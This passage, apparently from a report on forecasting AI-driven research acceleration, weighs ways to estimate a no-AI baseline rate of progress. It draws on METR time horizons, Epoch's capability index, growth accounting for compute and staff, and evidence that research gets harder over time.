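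An earlier rate of progress may be a more useful baseline for forecasters than any of the four worlds, because they need a question that someone can settle later. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) defined a threefold acceleration in terms of effective compute, a measure that combines the compute used in training with improvements in algorithms. Participants estimated the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor in two years as it had in an earlier six-year period. This is an observed speed-up, so it would count even if more money and chips had caused all of it. The participants' written reasons suggested to METR that some participants had understood the question differently.

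## Extrapolating from earlier rates of progress

The simplest estimate of the no-AI baseline is the rate of progress from before AI could help laboratories much, which forecasters can look up in existing records. This estimate is correct if laboratories were advancing at a steady pace then and would have kept to that pace without AI.

### From an old trend to a missing rate

To make the estimate, you choose a measure such as the ECI and a period when AI gave researchers little help. You fit a line or curve to the scores of the best models from that period and extend it to the present. Dividing the present rate of progress by the rate on the extended curve gives the AI acceleration factor.

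Extrapolating from earlier rates of progress requires no control group and does not rely on researchers' beliefs about their own productivity. It assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without AI assistance. The estimate of AI's effect is too high if a better training method would have raised the pace anyway, and too low if progress would have slowed because good ideas were running out.

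The estimated speedup also depends on which curve is used to extrapolate. Suppose a laboratory's best model gained 6 points in 2020, 7 in 2021 and 8 in 2022, before the staff had useful AI tools, and then gained 14 in 2026. A straight line through the early years rises by about 7 points a year, which gives a speedup factor of 14 ÷ 7 = 2.0. But the yearly gain was growing by a point a year. If that growth had continued, the laboratory would have gained 12 points in 2026 without AI, and the factor would be only about 1.2. Three years of noisy scores can hardly show which curve is right, and the gap between the curves grows with every year of extrapolation.

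### METR's doubling times

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They already suspected that the trend had sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170, with doubling times for three periods that all end in late 2025.

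| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Doublings a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 4.1 |

Suppose someone in January 2026 took the rate since 2024 as the current one. Progress was then 196.5 ÷ 88.6 = 2.2 times as fast as in the full series, and 130.8 ÷ 88.6 = 1.5 times as fast as in the series since 2023. The claim that the rate of progress had doubled was therefore true only against the full series, although both baselines came from the same organisation and the same measure.

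Both baselines overlap with the periods they are compared with. The series since 2019 includes every model in the series since 2024, so the recent speed-up raises the baseline rate. Suppose horizons doubled 1.5 times a year for five years and then four times a year for two. The average over all seven years is 2.2 doublings a year, so progress in the last two years was 1.8 times as fast as the average. It was 2.7 times as fast as in the first five years.

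Ending the early period at the end of 2023 removes the overlap but leaves only a handful of models. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of roughly 0.04 minutes, or about two seconds, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled about 6.5 times in four years, or 1.6 times a year. The rate since 2024 is about 2.5 times as high. However, the confidence interval for GPT-2 runs from almost zero to 0.13 minutes, so the starting point is very uncertain.

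Changing the tasks also changed the trend, even though the models stayed the same. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend line steeper, reducing the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The rate since 2024 went from 1.8 to 2.2 times the rate over the full series. The full series combines new estimates for later models with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR had not retested.

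In early March 2026, METR revised the values again because a penalty term in its statistical model had made the fitted curves too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. METR did not publish new doubling times with the correction. The effect on a two-year trend is probably small, since a 20% cut to the last value removes about a third of a doubling out of roughly eight. Over six months, with only two doublings, the same cut would remove about a sixth of the growth.

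The data are too noisy to measure progress over short windows, even though such windows would isolate the months when AI assistance grew fastest. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. The problem is worse for newer models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at the pace METR had measured since 2024.

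With the last entry in its log of updates, from May 2026, METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Time horizons can therefore provide an earlier rate of progress for comparison, but they cannot reliably show how fast the best models were improving in autumn 2026.

Time horizons measured on real work might provide the missing baseline, but they may follow a different trend from METR's chart. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of that chart with the length of research tasks that AI completes at OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, that length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The comparison can't supply a no-AI rate, though, because OpenAI's researchers were already using agents heavily then.

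### The same calculation with the ECI

The ECI still separates the newest models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch gave a score of 167 to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. That is an increase of 17 points in just under 13 months, or about 16 points a year.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares earlier and later rates of progress using the 17 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 that set a new record when they came out. Epoch fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend and tried 5,000 dates for the bend. The date that left the smallest errors was 8 April 2024. The ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, a slope ratio (the later slope divided by the earlier one) of 1.85. Epoch rounds this to a 90% acceleration.

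The current rate of 16 points a year is about 1.9 times the rate before April 2024 and almost exactly the rate since then. Using the earlier rate as the no-AI baseline implies that AI has nearly doubled the rate of progress, while using the later rate implies almost no acceleration.

Epoch's 90% interval for the early slope is wide, from 6 to 11 points a year. Even if the present rate were known exactly, it could be 1.5 to 2.7 times the early rate. The interval for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, and the bend could have come between March 2023 and August 2024.

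The cause is a shortage of early models. In Epoch's table, only six of the 17 record-setters came before the bend, four of them before 2023. Epoch normally leaves models that old out of the index because few benchmarks cover them. For this study it accepted models with as few as three benchmark scores, though every record-setter had at least four. Even so, it found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020 and started the series at the end of 2021.

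GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, then held the record until the end of February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus beat it by less than one point. This flat year has a large effect on the slope because the series is so short. The table below uses the scores from Epoch's study to calculate the early rate from different pairs of models, and divides the present rate of 16 points a year by each result.

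| Early period | Gain in points | Points a year | Present rate ÷ early rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 21.8 | 17 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 7.2 | 7 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 8.0 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20 |

These ratios are cruder than a fitted line because each early rate depends on just two scores. The first row relies on Gopher, an early DeepMind model whose score could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 110. But the ratios still show how much the choice of early period matters, since progress now is slightly slower than it was before ChatGPT in the first row and twenty times as fast in the last.

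Epoch's fit uses all the record-setting models, so it depends less on any one of them. Its conclusions also change little when Epoch drops the pre-2023 models. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of 2,000 random resamplings of the data, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity. This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but the earlier rate remains too uncertain to serve as a baseline.

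### Which curve to extend

Two straight lines can describe a trend that speeds up, but so can a smooth curve. If progress has been accelerating smoothly all along, a curve fitted to the early years would give a higher baseline today than a straight line would. Epoch AI's earlier analysis did not compare its two lines with a smooth curve, but its larger study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), did.

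The study uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the WeirdML benchmark, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another was a line that could bend once, and a third used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five were smooth curves that steepen over time, and the most extreme of them reaches infinity at a definite date.

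More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Epoch fitted each curve to the early models alone, measured the error in its predictions for later ones, then added the next model and repeated. The main measure was the error over the following six months.

On three of the four measures, Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across those three. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several smooth curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine how fast progress is growing. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best, and there was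 no sign of acceleration.

Testing how well a curve predicts actual progress cannot identify the right no-AI baseline, because actual progress includes any gains from AI assistance. If AI had started to speed up research in 2025, the most accurate curve would bend upwards in 2025, and extending it would include AI's contribution in the baseline.

Fitting a single line across the jump also makes yearly progress look faster, because the one-time gain becomes part of the slope. In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. The reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. If a single fitted line covers only a year, a 5-point jump can add about 5 points to the apparent annual pace.

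The reasoning line has also predicted well so far. Epoch fitted it to record-setting models up to June 2026, and extending it to early September gives a score of about 165, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, well within that range, so the ECI shows no clear second acceleration after the one in 2024.

All of this assumes the indexes track real capability equally well before and after the bend. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon could come from a shared flaw in measurement. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One plausible source of such a flaw is the choice of tasks. Epoch notes that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and laboratories can therefore train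 models by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model when it succeeds). Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### The bend came before the coding agents

The 2024 acceleration happened too early for coding agents to have caused it. Epoch's best estimate is that progress sped up in April 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and in METR's first trial, which began that same month, developers were slower with AI than without it.

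Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, puts the gap at 18 months or more. Popst doubts that AI sped up anyone at a laboratory before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, released in the autumn of 2025. That is one person's impression, and some researchers probably benefited earlier. But even generous figures for AI's help in 2024 are too small to explain the bend. The median answer in the late-2024 survey of frontier researchers was a speedup of 1.15 times. If that had applied to all progress, it would have raised the ECI's early slope from 8.3 points a year to about 9.5. The actual slope after the bend was 15.5, or 1.6 times as high.

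Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, along with heavier use of reinforcement learning and of computing power while a model works on its answer. These changes came within a few months of one another, so the data cannot separate their effects. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits this explanation. If AI had made research faster in general, progress should have sped up on all four measures, whereas reinforcement learning should help most on the kinds of tasks laboratories trained for. Epoch suggests that WeirdML's tight limits made it unlike those tasks. But Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration there.

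A simple before-and-after comparison attributes all of this increase to AI assistance. The present rate is 7.7 points a year higher than the rate before April 2024, but the average slope between then and the end of 2025 was already 7.2 points higher. If reasoning models would have arrived on the same schedule without AI's help, something other than AI assistance caused nearly all of the apparent doubling.

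The timing argument is weaker under a broader definition of AI assistance. Laboratories can train models on AI-written data, or have AI grade a model's answers, without coding agents. If the no-AI baseline also excludes those uses, some of the 2024 acceleration may be due to AI, though the trend cannot show how much.

The same problem arises with later bends, even though researchers by then had much better tools. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examines Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the model seemed to represent six months of progress in two. Todd considers several explanations. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up. The company might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which the model's fivefold price suggests. Models might have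 learned general skills that make long tasks suddenly easier, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive.

Todd thinks the first two are the most plausible. The last would require AI to have tripled the pace of progress, but Todd estimates, from researchers' productivity rather than from the trend, that AI had raised it by a factor of only about 1.2. The benchmark scores would have looked the same under any of the four explanations.

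### Using the later trend as the baseline

One reply is to estimate the baseline from progress after the trend changed in 2024. If reasoning models caused that change and human researchers would have built them anyway, a world without AI assistance would have them too. Its rate of progress would be closer to 15 points a year than to 8. With that baseline, the AI acceleration factor is about 1.

METR similarly compared Anthropic's present pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the ratio was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index, and that METR warned that the earlier rate might have been unusually low. The ratio for the industry's best public models was about 1, partly because the Anthropic comparison also included some unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the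 public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

The later trend better matches a world with reasoning models but no AI assistance, though laboratories were using more and more AI throughout the period. The ideal baseline would come from the months after reasoning models arrived and before AI began to help much. If that help began with Claude Code, the window runs from September 2024 to February 2025 and contains only two record-setting models, o1-mini and o1. The gain between them is equivalent to 23 points a year, which would mean that progress has since slowed by 30%. This rate is weak evidence because it depends on two models released three months apart.

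If Popst is right that AI hardly helped until the autumn of 2025, the window can run from o1-mini to GPT-5. Six models set records in that window, and the rate of progress was about 15 points a year. Dividing the present rate of 16 points a year by this earlier rate gives a factor of about 1.1. METR's first trial somewhat supports using this longer window, though it tested open-source developers rather than laboratory staff.

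Any AI help during the window makes that factor too low. Suppose AI was already speeding up progress by an average of 10% between September 2024 and August 2025. Without AI, the rate would have been about 13.5 points a year, and the factor would be about 1.2. The correction is simple, but the 10% can't be worked out from the trend and has to come from other evidence, such as surveys or records of how much work researchers complete. A comparison with an uncorrected baseline from this period mainly measures what newer tools have added to those of 2024 and 2025. It is closer to a frozen-tools comparison than to a comparison with a laboratory that never adopted AI.

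Noise in the scores matters at least as much. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, extends about three points on either side of its score. An error of that size in GPT-6 Astra's score would put the current rate anywhere from 13 to 19 points a year. The speedup factor would then be between 0.9 and 1.3, so AI might have sped up progress by a quarter or not at all.

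The later trend might also have slowed without AI. Popst suggests that the acceleration was temporary, because laboratories were expanding expensive new training methods from a very low starting point and could not sustain that rate. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, similarly describes a scenario in which the time horizon returns to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. If the early gains from reinforcement learning had run out and the ECI would have been rising by only 10 points a year without AI, the present rate of 16 would mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.6. The public record would still show a nearly straight line since 2024, because AI would have made up for the slowdown.

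## Adjusting for more computing power and more staff

A trend from before AI assistance also comes from a time when laboratories were much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It has also hired many more people. With the added chips and researchers, Anthropic would presumably have run more experiments and found improvements sooner even if its staff had never used AI. Using its 2023 pace as the no-AI baseline therefore credits AI with any speedup that came from the extra computing power and staff.

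### Growth accounting

Economists had the same problem working out how much of a country's growth comes from better technology rather than from more workers and machines. Their method, growth accounting, multiplies the growth of each input by a weight for how strongly output responds to it, adds up the results, and subtracts the total from the growth of output. They call the remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, and treat it as a rough measure of technical progress.

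For AI research, the inputs are staff and computing power for experiments. The weight on each input is its elasticity, the exponent that says how strongly progress responds to it. At an elasticity of 0.5, four times the input gives twice the rate. Because these effects multiply, the calculation divides where the economists subtract:

remainder = observed speed-up ÷ speed-up expected from the inputs

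If AI is the only other thing that changed, the remainder is the AI acceleration factor.

Cunningham and colleagues take the weights on staff and compute from companies' budgets. A company that wants the most research for its money shifts spending between staff and chips until an extra dollar brings the same gain from either. At that point, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that weight, if a laboratory's staff grows 2.5-fold in a year and its compute for experiments grows 3.3-fold, its research effort grows by 2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3), or about threefold. A company's budget reflects only what it believes staff and chips are worth, and it may misjudge their value.

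The remainder also includes everything else that changed the pace. Researchers may have found a new method, such as reasoning models, that they would have found without AI. A laboratory may have been lucky with its experiments, learned from a rival or hired better people. The remainder includes errors in measuring progress or inputs too. Suppose a laboratory's pace seems to have doubled and its inputs explain a 1.6-fold rise, which leaves a remainder of 1.25. If the pace actually rose only 1.8-fold, the remainder is 1.125, and half the gain that seemed to come from AI was measurement error.

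The remainder can also include some of the effect of inputs. Todd suspects that Claude Mythos Preview scored so high partly because its training run was unusually large. If so, growth accounting should subtract that run's effect, and anyone who underestimates the size of the run will attribute some of the effect of the extra chips to something else.

### The exponents for labour and compute

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a formula for the pace of algorithmic progress in which each input is a multiple of its starting level:

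pace = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1 because a laboratory whose staff all worked twice as fast, with twice the compute for experiments, would do twice as much research each week. This ignores diminishing returns to research effort. It also treats having twice as many chips as equivalent to having chips that run twice as fast, a simplification that Greenblatt thinks matters little in practice.

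The split between labour and compute is a matter of judgement. Greenblatt leans towards 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, but also finds a split of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either direction. The budget estimate, in which a third of the cost goes to researchers, is close to giving labour 0.3. Greenblatt trusts this kind of formula for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and thinks it could be quite wrong beyond that.

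In this formula, more labour means the same people working faster. Entering a headcount instead treats adding researchers as equivalent to speeding them up, although Greenblatt considers extra people much less useful. Ten people working in parallel may duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, while one person working ten times as fast can use each result to choose the next experiment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) allows for a similar loss in its model of AI research, where doubling all research effort at once may less than double the pace.

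### The invented laboratory grows

The invented laboratory made 1 unit of progress a year before it had AI tools and now makes 2. Suppose it also quadrupled its compute for experiments and doubled its staff over the same period, and that its units measure algorithmic progress. Its inputs alone then predict a pace of

4^0.45 × 2^0.55 = 1.87 × 1.46 = 2.73 units a year

Against that baseline, the AI acceleration factor is 2 ÷ 2.73 = 0.73, as if AI had slowed the laboratory's research by 27%.

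Greenblatt's other exponents give similar results. A labour exponent of 0.7 gives a baseline of 2.46 units and a factor of 0.81, while a labour exponent of 0.3 gives a baseline of 3.25 units and a factor of 0.62. If doubling the staff helped only as much as making everyone 1.5 times as fast, the original exponents would give a baseline of 2.33 units and a factor of 0.86.

The factor also depends on what the units measure. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. If the laboratory's units measured all its progress, and its training runs kept contributing at the old rate, the baseline would be (2/3 × 2.73) + 1/3 = 2.15 units and the factor would be 0.93, still below 1.

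This odd result comes from assuming that the next improvement is as easy to find as the last one. If the laboratory has already made the easy discoveries, its larger staff and extra chips would produce fewer than 2.73 units a year without AI.

Real laboratories give the same odd result. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort was tripling every year, so at constant difficulty the pace of algorithmic progress should rise ninefold in two years. Even if algorithms account for only two-thirds of progress, the total pace should rise more than sixfold. But the ECI rose at a steady rate of roughly 15 points a year over the two years to September 2026. A no-AI baseline needs to adjust the old rate for both the extra people and chips, which raise it, and the growing difficulty of research, which lowers it.

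### How fast the inputs have grown

Cunningham and colleagues collected most of the estimates below, and the figures for spending come from Epoch AI.

| Input | Estimated growth | Problem for the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train models | 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 | Few figures for models since 2024 |
| AI chips worldwide | 3.3 times a year | Covers every use of the chips |
| Spending on compute | 4 times a year at Anthropic, 3 times at OpenAI | Includes running models for customers |
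| Staff at frontier laboratories | 2 to 3 times a year, 2023 to 2025 | Includes people who do no research |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs models for internal coding | 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 | Starting share unknown |

None of these figures shows how one laboratory's compute for experiments changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its R&D compute for the final training runs of its models and 90% for experiments. If the share for experiments stayed at 90%, compute for experiments would grow as fast as total R&D compute. But if the total quadrupled while that share fell to 70%, compute for experiments would grow only 3.1-fold.

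Spending is a poor measure of computing power because the price of computing changes. Todd reports that the price fell by around 30% a year until early 2026, then rose by 30% in four months. A laboratory that spends four times as much buys 5.7 times as much computing if the price has fallen by 30%, but only 3.1 times as much if it has risen by 30%. With an exponent of 0.45, compute would multiply the expected pace by 2.2 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Correcting for prices is difficult because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, no standard price index covers a mix of chips that get cheaper and researchers who do not.

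Computing bills also cover uses other than research. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) projected that OpenAI's cloud computing bill for 2025 would exceed $15 billion, including the cost of running models. When customers use ChatGPT more, the bill rises, but OpenAI's researchers can't run any more experiments than before.

Total headcount can also overstate growth in research staff. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026 as it tried to sell more to businesses. People Matters' *OpenAI to grow workforce by nearly 80% in 2026* (2026) puts the starting figure at about 4,500 and lists sales and product development among the areas for new jobs, along with research and engineering. If 1,500 of the original staff were researchers and only 500 of the 3,500 recruits joined them, the company would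 grow 1.8-fold but its research staff only 1.3-fold. With an exponent of 0.55, the expected pace of research would be 37% faster based on total headcount but 17% faster based on research staff.

Epoch AI compiles the figures in *AI companies* from company statements and press reports, and warns that companies may count staff differently. It counts the main AI division at Google but the whole company at OpenAI, including support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside that division. These differences affect comparisons between companies more than the measured growth of any one company, unless that company reorganises. The figure for Google, for example, jumped when it merged two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain.

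Computing power for running models is now a research input too, because coding agents use it. A 100-fold rise in six months is slightly more than a doubling every month. Epoch found a similar rate in October 2026 for the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers used.

Cunningham and colleagues count the computing power that runs AI agents as a third research input, alongside staff and compute for experiments. That suits their question of how total research effort grows. An estimate of the no-AI baseline has to leave this input out, because the agents are the AI assistance whose effect is being measured. Subtracting their growth along with that of ordinary inputs would remove some of AI's contribution from the remainder. The baseline can still include the chips as extra compute for experiments.

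Cunningham and colleagues list what companies would need to publish to fill these gaps:

- staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately
- spending on compute for experiments, by research area and over time
- spending on running models for research, for which no public data exist
- total R&D spending, with a price index to go with it
- the compute used to train new models

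Outsiders could use these figures to estimate how much growth in staff and computing power alone had raised a company's expected pace of research. They would still need to know how the two combine to produce progress, and how much harder research had become.

### Whether labour can replace compute

Researchers with few chips can partly compensate by designing their experiments more carefully. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, labour and compute replace each other easily. Below 1, the scarcer input increasingly holds research back. At 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, as a delivery firm needs one driver for each van. Greenblatt's formula corresponds to a σ of 1.

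Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four laboratories, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period, so if the two replace each other easily, the laboratories should have greatly increased their compute per employee. The estimate, based on 27 observations (one per company per year), was 2.58, which means that compute and labour are good substitutes.

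They then measured compute as the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Researchers may need experiments this large because some results from small models do not carry over to big ones. Each chip-hour has become cheaper, but the largest runs have grown so fast that the cost of an experiment this size has risen faster than wages. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments of this size at all.

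The data behind both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Dividing research compute by training compute therefore gives the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments suggests a very different ratio. Even the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, which would make labour and compute mild complements rather than substitutes.

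Whitfill and Wu are among Cunningham's co-authors on the 2026 paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. The table below shows what each possibility would mean for the invented laboratory, which has doubled its staff and quadrupled its compute for experiments. In this example, its largest training runs have also quadrupled in size, so it can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before.

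| How labour and compute combine | Compute input | No-AI baseline | AI acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes (σ = 2.58) | All compute for experiments | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) | All compute for experiments | 2.73 | 0.73 |
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | All compute for experiments | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) | Frontier-sized experiments | 1.46 | 1.37 |
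| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Frontier-sized experiments | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The rows with fixed proportions assume that the laboratory had no spare staff or compute at the start. In the last row, the extra people have no compute to use, so the baseline stays at the old rate and AI gets credit for the whole speed-up. None of the rows accounts for research getting harder.

For the invented laboratory, the choice of compute input matters more than the exact value of σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83. At that value, unlimited labour with fixed compute could speed up research at most about thirtyfold, whereas Greenblatt's formula sets no limit if extended that far. The two differ greatly on what superhuman AI could do, but the laboratory's inputs grow much less, and a σ of 0.83 gives a baseline of 2.70 units, almost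 the same as Greenblatt's 2.73.

Past growth in compute and labour provides some evidence on which kind of compute to count. In an online exchange about these models, a critic pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while human labour in frontier research had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If labour and total compute were poor substitutes, the shortage of people should by now have made extra chips nearly useless. Laboratories still want more chips, which counts against a low σ for total compute. Another participant replied that the number of frontier-sized experiments had probably changed little over the decade, so σ could still be low for those experiments.

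The growth figures are consistent with that reply. If the computing power of a laboratory's chips grew 3.3-fold a year and the computing power used in its largest training runs grew 4.5-fold, the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run would fall by about a quarter each year. But the figure for training runs is a long-term, industry-wide trend, and few estimates exist for recent models.

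Laboratories could test this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of staff and compute, which would be expensive, or varying AI labour instead of human labour, which would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but at least they would be about the teams whose exponents are in question.

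### Algorithmic progress that depends on scale

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the rise in capability that larger training runs do not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this method to calculating the Solow residual. The method normally assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models. Some used the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, and others used the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training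 run, even though its design stayed the same. Most of the later refinements they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, and less than tenfold in total.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated that algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM. The switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both changes help more in larger training runs.

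Some measured algorithmic progress may therefore come from the growth of training compute. Suppose a method discovered years ago cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 at the scale of last year's training run and by a factor of 13 at the scale of this year's. A laboratory that invents nothing but trains the larger model will seem to have made 1.3-fold algorithmic progress. If its staff started using coding agents that year, an outsider might credit the agents. A laboratory with the same chips and no agents would have made the same gain, so the gain belongs in the no-AI baseline. Including it raises the baseline and lowers the AI acceleration factor.

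The measured rate also depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text, a design called mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer, which is 0% growth a year. A claim that AI has doubled algorithmic progress therefore needs a reference algorithm as well as a no-AI baseline.

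Cunningham and colleagues say that these experiments show conclusively that the usual model is wrong. The evidence seems less conclusive about the size of the effect at the frontier, because the largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the 2023 figures rely on a very long extrapolation. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer curves by 25% in either direction. But their study stops at 2023 and excludes reasoning models and reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how much of the progress since then depends on scale.

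Estimates could also miss some of AI's contribution if the benefits of better algorithms depend on training compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until a laboratory has enough compute to use them. If AI helped researchers find such algorithms today, the laboratory's models would improve only after it bought more chips, so its current rate of progress would understate what AI had added to its research.

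They also suggest that laboratories may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to keep buying chips. Researchers with limited compute might have looked for methods that work well in small runs, as some university researchers do. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have had fewer chips without AI tools, so their researchers might have made different discoveries. Subtracting the effect of scale from the actual record of progress would not show how fast they would have made those discoveries.

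## Adjusting for problems that get harder

The invented laboratory's no-AI baseline of 2.73 units a year, and so its AI acceleration factor of 0.73, depends on the assumption that research is as easy now as it was before. Economists have tested that assumption in many industries and usually found it wrong, because a steady rate of progress tends to take more research effort every year.

### More researchers for the same progress

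Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated research productivity by dividing the rate of progress by the research effort behind it. They did this for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the US economy. If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could improve a product by the same percentage every year. For companies and the whole economy, they measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

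The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Growth in the economy's efficiency had slowed by a factor of less than two, so most of the fall in research productivity comes from adding researchers without increasing growth.

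They describe this pattern with a law:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × research inputs × efficiency^(−β)

Efficiency is whatever the field is trying to improve, such as transistors per chip. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as efficiency rises. If β is 0, research never gets harder. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the percentage gain each researcher produces.

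| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields (two versions) | 1969–2009 | −6.2% and −9.9% | 11 and 7 | 4.5 and 7.2 |
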